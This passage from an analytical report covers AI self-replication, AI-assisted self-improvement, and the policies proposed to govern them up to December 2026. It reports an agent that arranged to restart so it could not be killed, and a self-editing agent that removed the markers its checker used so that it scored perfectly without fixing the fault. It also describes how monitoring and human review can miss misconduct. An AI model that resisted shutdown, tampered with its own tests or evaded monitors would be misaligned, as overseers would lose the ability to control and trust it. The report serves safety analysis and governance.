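A copy would need at least six attempts at the larger Qwen model's success rate of 19%, and at least two at Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 81%. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) expresses the same condition in terms of speed, arguing that an agent can persist if it creates copies faster than people take them down, as in the recall of a physical replicator.

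Time might not limit replication much. Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy could make 240 hour-long attempts in that time, so a success rate of about 0.4% would be enough to sustain the population. The least realistic part of this calculation is the assumption that suitable targets never run out. A worm that needs GPUs would soon exhaust the supply of vulnerable machines that have them.

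### Paying for computers

A copy could also rent a computer. Air and colleagues put the price of hardware for the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that earned less than this would stop when its money ran out. RepliBench tests whether agents can buy computing, but none of the complete replication tests required a copy to earn the money to rent its hardware.

Even a profitable agent might not be able to support many copies. If the work it does could bring in a total of $4,800 a day, that would pay for 100 to 200 copies, and any more would have to find other work. Moore's gold-extracting machines would have had the same problem. Cloud companies could also refuse to serve customers they could not identify, which would give them the power that suppliers have in a vitamin architecture.

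Guan and colleagues' worm avoided both limits by running on computers it had taken over, so each new copy cost its operator nothing. Theft is the standard weakness of a vitamin architecture, and in this case the replicator itself would steal the computing power it needs.

If models could run on cheaper hardware, they could also copy themselves to far more computers. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be able to copy themselves on household devices within months. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* gives smart ovens and Android TV boxes as examples. The warning is a forecast based on Anthropic's own experiments, not a report of a model spreading this way.

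In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. An ordinary worm called Mirai had already taken over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices in 2016. A worm that used a language model could also adapt when people fixed the weakness it had been using.

### Removing every copy

In most of the replication tests, nobody tried to remove the copies. Pan and colleagues told one agent to prevent its process from being killed and then tried to stop it, but it had arranged to restart automatically. This was a single trial, though, and the researchers could still have switched off the computer. A fairer test would let defenders search for the copies, disconnect machines and close accounts while the agent tried to keep running.

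*Signals in the Noise*, published in June 2026, states that current agents cannot replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. It relies on the AI Security Institute's 2025 findings. The experiments of May and June 2026 have made this claim outdated if "fully autonomous" means copying without human help on a prepared network. The claim may still be right about an agent that would have to find its own computers, keep them running and survive attempts to remove it.

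ABC News reported in *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) that Anthropic thought a replicator on household devices "would be challenging to shut down". Few people would notice an extra program on their oven, and many would not know how to remove it. Even if defenders removed every running copy of an open-weight model, its weights would still be available to anyone who wanted to start again. In some of Air and colleagues' trials, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine.

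## AI that helps to build its successors, 2025 and 2026

When an AI system copies its own weights to another computer, the copy is no more capable than the original. Self-improvement would produce a more capable system, but the term covers very different activities: a program editing its own code, a model learning from its own output, or a company's models doing much of the research on its next model. People have different amounts of control in each case, so the same constraints may not suit all of them.

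### A program that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, described a coding agent that rewrites itself. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests its changes instead of proving that they are worthwhile. The agent consists of an existing language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. It can edit the code but not the model. Each round has four steps:

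1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent may be chosen.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

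The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. On SWE-bench, which uses problems from existing software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from mundane changes. One let the agent replace a few words in a file instead of overwriting all of it, and another made the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt.

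Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents were also better at making improvements by running a version in which the original agent made every change. Its results improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is some evidence of recursive self-improvement, though of a limited kind, because the language model and the outer program never changed.

The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. A hidden fault in the agent's code could carry over to a new model in the same way.

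The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits. The researchers monitored the changes and recorded each agent's ancestry, but nobody had to approve a change before the next round built on it.

### A test within the machine's reach

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the machine to fix a fault in the agent. When the record of the agent's work grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not, and even made up the results. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code mark each real use of a tool. A hidden program then searched the model's own text for these markers, since finding one there would show that the model was imitating a tool instead of using it.

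One variant earned a perfect score of 2 after only two changes, but it had disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers that the checking program relied on, without fixing the original fault. The best variant that did not cheat scored 1.67.

The researchers saw less cheating when they hid the checking program, but hiding it was not enough, because the program relied on evidence produced by code that the agent could edit. A test of a self-modifying machine is reliable only if both the test and the evidence it uses are out of the machine's reach.

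When an ordinary machine cheats on a test, a person has written the deception, as when a carmaker programs engines to recognise an emissions test. Here a search for high scores produced the deception without anyone writing it, and a high score also made the cheating agent more likely to become a parent and pass the trick on. A rule against letting a machine edit its own tests, or the records they depend on, would therefore be a distinct constraint. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related constraint, an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

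Later systems make such rules harder to apply. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, leaving no natural pause for a safety test. Hyperagents goes furthest of the 2026 successors. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it also makes the procedure for generating modifications editable and improves performance in several domains. Designers must decide more carefully which parts a machine cannot edit as it gains control over more of its own procedure.

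### A model trained on its own output

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its language model's weights. Training changes them, and companies now train models partly on text that the models themselves produce. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an important method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely.

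A model that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, and training can make that success more common. This method has nothing to reinforce if the model never solves the problem or if no program can recognise a solution. It has therefore helped most with coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Salvaggio compares a closed loop of this kind to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. He argues that the system would amplify a few habits until they drowned out everything else, and that real progress would need more varied input. The comparison fits less well when a checking program brings in information from outside the model, for instance by running the model's code, and when people supply new problems.

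But if the checking program wrongly accepts a shortcut, training will make the shortcut more common. It will then be somewhere in billions of weights, where it is much harder to find and remove than a bad line of code.

### A company whose models do research

According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its Claude models had written 80% of the code merged into its software. In an October securities filing, the company put the share at over 90% for September and reported that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures measure the quantity of code, and a thousand lines of routine code may matter less than ten lines that make a new training method work.

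In September, Anthropic also published a measure of AI involvement in its research work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The headline figure of 26 percent was for August, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude studied how staff and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

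By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work was fully autonomous. Such a large rise is probably real even if the ratings are rough. The exact level is less certain because the rater was also a Claude model and may have the same blind spots as the one it was rating.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

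From August to October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is a separate question from how much of the work AI does. It published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

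Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends heavily on the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
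| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the evidence of acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. People who watch only public releases may therefore notice a change late.

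METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff reported early signs that it might soon.

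Readers cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment and could disclose where its findings relied on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR's conclusion is still better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because METR controlled the analysis.

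The doubling also affects Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. That is a much larger gain than METR's estimate might suggest, but both figures could be roughly right, because writing code is only one part of developing a model.

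Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can raise output. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project coding and the other half planning, waiting for results and interpreting them. If coding becomes 12 times faster, each project takes about 54% as long, so the researcher can complete about 1.8 times as many in the same period. Even instant coding would only double the number.

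The 45-fold rise in code per engineer suggests that people are also doing different things with their time. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. If the extra ideas are worse on average, or the experiments must share the same computers, the number of experiments will rise faster than progress.

The bottleneck might not last, because AI could take over some of the planning and interpretation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own view. Her extrapolation depends on that condition, and a single doubling is not enough evidence to tell whether the returns on further improvement will rise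 or fall. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Where models fall short in research

Well-specified tasks leave out much of what researchers do. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning a research project, and grades the results as it would a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average.

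Epoch published a new round on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

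Salvaggio describes a similar result from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept using approaches that were plainly failing.

These results are compatible with METR's, because a model that sets up experiments quickly can speed up a laboratory while people still decide which experiments are worth doing. The weaknesses may also shrink quickly. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about three weeks. But if a model judged proposals for its successor, a preference for its own work would be a serious flaw, because each round of development could then reinforce the model's habits instead of producing real improvements.

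### Whose "self" is improving

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. His answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary and which automatic signal replaces human judgement.

If only Claude counts as the system, there is little self-improvement at Anthropic, because people choose the company's goals, pay for the computers, decide when to train a model and approve its release. Machine tools have long made parts for better machine tools, and nobody concluded that lathes needed ethical rules of their own. The company as a whole does improve itself, but it is a corporation, and the law already has ways of regulating corporations.

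People can keep the power to approve each step of AI development while losing the ability to judge it. An engineer who wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500. Reading them all at 300 lines an hour would take 15 hours. The engineer would therefore have to trust a summary or an automated test for most of the code, and might approve changes that no person has read.

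People can inspect only a small part of what Anthropic's agents do, according to the company's own figures on oversight. IT之家 reports that the company analysed over a billion decisions by agents in August, and that its real-time monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, those 50 take one person about a working day, and reviewing all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time staff.

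The 50 are the cases ranked most urgent, so they are more useful than a random sample of the same size, provided the ranking is good. If the automated system ranks one kind of misconduct too low, people may never see it. They would then be judging the machine by evidence that machines had selected, much as the program that checked for markers did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Directors of ordinary companies approve work they could not check line by line, and auditors rarely examine every transaction. Approval based on summaries can likewise be meaningful if reviewers sometimes refuse, can obtain evidence from an independent source, and have time to use it. All three conditions become harder to meet as the work speeds up. A laboratory can also use an AI model to help build the next one before anyone outside knows the first model exists.

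Competition may weaken human approval as a safeguard even when people understand the risk. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding alongside calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down. He wanted companies to coordinate, since one that paused alone might fall behind. Under that pressure, a person who can still refuse approval has a strong reason to give it.

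### Which differences are already present

Some of the differences from ordinary machines remain even when people stay involved. An agent that edits itself can make its last safety test out of date in one round, and a company that trains a new model must test it again even if people approved every step. Faults can also pass from one version to the next, as the trick of removing the markers could have.

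Harms have become harder to trace to a responsible person, but this has only partly created a responsibility gap. An engineer may be unable to explain code that Claude wrote and another model checked. The company that chose to use the code is still easy to identify, so a court would know whom to hold liable even if nobody could explain how the fault arose.

Unlimited multiplication and resistance to shutdown depend much more on people giving up control. The Darwin Gödel Machine made one new agent per round and stopped after the number of rounds its researchers chose. A company can likewise cut off the computers used for a training run or refuse to start the run. This would change if AI systems could obtain their own computers and start new training runs without permission, or if a company depended on them so heavily that it could no longer stop them without serious harm to itself.

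For now, people remain involved in AI development partly because models are bad at choosing research questions and recognising failure. If models become good at both, companies will have less commercial reason to keep people involved, and human control will depend more on people deliberately choosing to preserve it.

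## Rules for copying and self-improvement, 2017 to December 2026

Drexler and his colleagues wrote the Foresight Guidelines for machines that nobody could build at the time. The rules proposed since 2017 concern AI systems, some of which can already copy themselves or help build their successors. Several of these rules specifically address copying or self-improvement, but most have no legal force.

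### Asilomar and Beijing

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held an AI conference at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The conference produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, but it does not specify any measures.

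Principle 22 is a distinct constraint, since it would be pointless for a machine that can neither copy nor change itself. Its weakness is the word "designed". The principle would not clearly apply to the agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because nobody designed them to multiply, yet some created far too many copies of a service when their only instruction was to keep it running. It is also not binding, although the list has collected 5,720 signatures and California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in a 2018 resolution.

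In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and produced a stricter rule, under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ..." (quoted in Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). The scientists called this a red line, a limit that nobody should cross.

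The Beijing rule is also distinct, and it covers systems that acquire the ability to copy or improve themselves by accident. It forbids the ability as well as the act, so a system could break the rule without ever copying itself. It also requires both human approval and human assistance, so a system that could do all the work alone would break the rule even if it had permission.

Developers have already broken this rule if it is read literally. Several open-weight models have copied themselves in laboratories without help after a researcher told them to. A regulator who enforced the rule as written would have to withdraw models that anyone can download, which may no longer be possible. A rule against only unapproved copying would be easier to obey, but regulators would learn of a violation only after the copies existed.

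### The European Union's law

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists models copying themselves or training other models among the "systemic risks" that the most capable general-purpose models might pose to society as a whole. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

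In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in every such model, including loss of control. The code lists self-replication and self-improvement as possible sources of that risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

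The worry in Recital 110 is about machines that copy themselves or build others, but the binding duty depends on how much computing went into training. It therefore applies equally to a model that only answers questions, and it may not cover small models that can copy themselves. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 14 billion parameters, the size of one that copied itself in Pan and colleagues' tests, would need about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 18 trillion fragments, less than a sixth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

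### A call for red lines

In September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly, a group of prominent people published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The call's supporters now include over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent figures, 15 of whom have won the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

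The *Global call for AI red lines* does not propose any specific red line, according to Wikipedia, though the campaign's website gives autonomous self-replication as an example. Leaving the lines open probably made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it also postponed the hardest part of the negotiation. The call itself sets no separate constraint on machines that copy or improve themselves, though an agreement that followed it might. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the call's deadline, governments had not reached an agreement.

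### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have written more precise rules. Their safety policies set levels of capability, called thresholds, at which the companies promise to take certain precautions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two capability levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it was a better research scientist than any human, or if it let the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI required stronger security for models at the High level, and promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

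The second test for the Critical level would take effect late. If "several months" means four, a company working at five times its 2024 pace would make 20 months' worth of progress before it had to stop. The first test could apply sooner, but only if evaluators agreed that a machine was better than any human scientist.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two levels. One was for a model whose use had substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace. The other was for a model that could do the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at a similar cost. The company saw the main danger as someone misusing such a model to build other powerful models unsafely, so its precautions concentrated on preventing theft of the weights, with a safety review before deployment or large-scale internal use.

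These thresholds are distinct constraints because they apply only to a model that can help make other models. None of them covers a model that copies itself without improving, though earlier policies did. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company dropped it the next year. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a less formal checkpoint in October 2024, and OpenAI's 2025 framework listed replication as a subject for research without setting a threshold. The experiments in which AI agents broke into computers and installed working copies came later, in 2026.

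### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can meet its threshold for automated research in either of two ways:

1. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year.

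The second way has two further conditions. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress would speed up still further if the trend continued.

"Progress" here means improvement in the models. Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would be a much lower threshold, since productivity can rise much faster than progress.

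On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. These statements can both be true because the documentation assessed a single model, while the filing was about where the research is heading.

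Relying on expectations has a clear advantage because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the company has built the better models. A rule that waits for a full year of doubled progress takes effect only after two years' worth of progress at the normal rate. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past.

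Measurement could hardly have settled the matter anyway. According to Zinner, the figures in Anthropic's private August risk report imply a speed-up of 1.97 times by METR's calculation, just short of the threshold. METR's November estimate was also close to two, with a wide margin of error. Outsiders can examine past results more easily than forecasts, and Anthropic had its forecasts for future models removed from METR's published assessment. The filing does not identify those models or state how much acceleration the company expects.

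### What meeting the threshold required

Under its policy for this situation, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of their internal workings. It wants its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. The company is to describe its progress in risk reports, which outside reviewers are to examine.

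None of these plans is a pause. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After the announcement, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, so the lack of a pause does not show that Anthropic ignored an immediate danger. The threshold is an early warning, and a company can reasonably respond by monitoring more closely, but a rule that leads only to closer monitoring will not slow the process itself.

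Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the companies write and can revise the frameworks themselves, and a company under commercial pressure may not choose strict ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also reads it to mean that the company's core business plan is to automate the improvement of its models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

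### Calls to slow down in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei urged companies to slow down because models were improving faster than safeguards and governance. Other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. According to the blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in the debate that followed is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

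Government leaders did not take up that question directly. On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories, mostly heads of state or government, came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States or China. They asked companies for safety protocols with mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

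The call does not mention copying or self-improvement. Everything in it would make sense for an AI system that could do neither, so it contains no constraint specific to those abilities. A future institution could make self-improvement one of its thresholds, but the signatories did not ask it to.

On 24 September the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing but asked for practical solutions. Four days later its policy director responded to the leaders' call in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He repeated a demand by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield AI companies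 from liability.

The demand is distinct, but its effect depends on what "recursive self-improvement" means. A definition that covers any use of AI to develop AI would require Anthropic to stop using Claude for most of its code, while one limited to AI that works with no human involvement would let companies carry on as they are. Brakel's statement also does not specify what evidence would show that the research was complete and the limit could end.

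The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments between the US government and AI companies, followed on 29 September. In December Reuters reported its first deadlines, for internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. The auditors might well examine how a company uses AI in research, but these measures would be just as useful if AI were never used to help build other AI.

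### A pause between generations

Amodei's later proposals deal with self-improvement more directly. In November he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises proposals he made to Axios, a news site, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases.

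The pause is a distinct constraint, and puts into practice the minimum interval between revisions that Ord's analysis suggested. It has the greatest effect when improvement is fastest. A company that needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the previous one can complete about four rounds a year. A 60-day pause would reduce that to between two and three, and a 90-day pause to two. If AI cut the development time to ten days, the company could complete 36 rounds a year without a pause but only five with a 60-day one.

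Like any fixed interval, it would not limit how much a model improves in each round. It might also miss improvements that need no new model, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine made to its own code.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit. Audits and resident evaluators do cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. The objection is weaker against the pause, which would set the leading companies back most because they have the best models for developing the next ones.

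OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits on capability instead. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

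Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks in basing the limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at AI research. The limit is also not specific to self-improvement, because it would apply equally to a model that people had designed without help from AI.

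In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to the news site Transformer, it was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The power to limit growth is probably not specific to self-improvement, because it could also apply to progress that came from hiring more people or buying more computers. This breadth may be an advantage, since the government would not have to prove that AI had caused the acceleration.

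### The rules compared

| Rule | What it covers | Trigger | What it demands | Binding? | Distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22 (2017) | AI designed to copy or recursively improve itself | Possible rapid growth in quality or quantity | Strict but unspecified safety measures | No | Yes |
| Beijing red line (2024) | Any AI system | Ability to copy or improve itself alone | Human approval and assistance | No | Yes |
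| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Usually, training with over 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Yes | Only the concern in Recital 110 |
| EU code of practice (2025) | The same models | Signing the code | Assessment of loss of control and three other risks | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Only in part |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Unacceptable AI risks | None specified | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | No | No |
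| OpenAI framework (April 2025) | Its own models | Large gains in research, up to five times the 2024 pace | Stronger security, then a halt | Company policy | Yes |
| Google DeepMind framework (September 2025) | Its own models | About twice the earlier pace, or automation of research teams | Security and safety reviews | Company policy | Yes |
| Anthropic policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Its own models and research | Twice the baseline pace, or replacement of all its researchers | Monitoring, security, tests and reports | Company policy | Yes |
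| Leaders' call (September 2026) | The most advanced AI models | Deployment, or unspecified capability thresholds | Tests, common standards, perhaps an institution | No | No |
| Future of Life Institute's demand (September 2026) | Use of recursive self-improvement | Immediate | Limits until research makes it safe | No | Yes |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Companies that signed | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Safety teams, auditors, internal controls | No | Not in these measures |
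| Amodei's pause (proposed) | New models used to develop others | Completion of a new model | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Not yet | Yes |
| OpenAI's common limits (proposed) | Models of companies that adopt them | A set level of loss and other measures | No further advance until monitoring improves | Not yet | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The most advanced AI models | A government decision | Limits on the growth of capabilities | Not yet | Probably not |

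The EU's Act is the only binding law in the table, and the duties it imposes are general. The rules that specifically address copying or self-improvement are either statements of principle or companies' promises about their own conduct. This may be partly because lawmakers need a definition that courts can apply, and nobody has agreed on one.

### Where ordinary development ends

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that some count any AI feedback that helps improve a model, while others count only AI that does all the work itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the narrower definition, under which a system must be able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously.

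Under the broad definition, self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A law that banned this would prohibit most current AI development. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was referring to full autonomy when he called self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The two men could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether self-improvement is already happening, depending on which definition each used.

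The narrow definition is easy to evade. Suppose an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor in a day, and an engineer takes one minute to approve the result. The system is not fully autonomous, even though the approval adds less than a tenth of one percent to the time. For the approval to be a meaningful check, the rule must also specify what the engineer has to examine and for how long.

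### Twenty-five researchers on red lines

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about this problem in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom 11 worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

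Some doubted that anyone could write a good red line. A forecasting researcher observed that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger behind it. "No AI may start an intelligence explosion" describes the danger but gives an inspector nothing to measure. "No AI may score above 80% on this research test" is easy to check, but a system could score above 80% and be harmless, or score lower and still speed up research.

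Another objection was that self-improvement has no clear lower limit, since even compiler optimisation could count. A compiler translates programmers' code into computer instructions, and an optimising compiler makes those instructions run faster. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so programmers can run a compiler on its own code and get a faster compiler, which is self-improvement under a literal reading of the Beijing rule.

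The faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the old one, so running it on its own code again produces the same program, and the improvement ends after one round. A rule could therefore exclude systems that improve themselves by a fixed method and apply only where each version can find improvements that the last one could not. This would exempt compilers, but regulators would still struggle with cases such as a coding agent that has completed 80 rounds of self-improvement and may or may not be about to level off.

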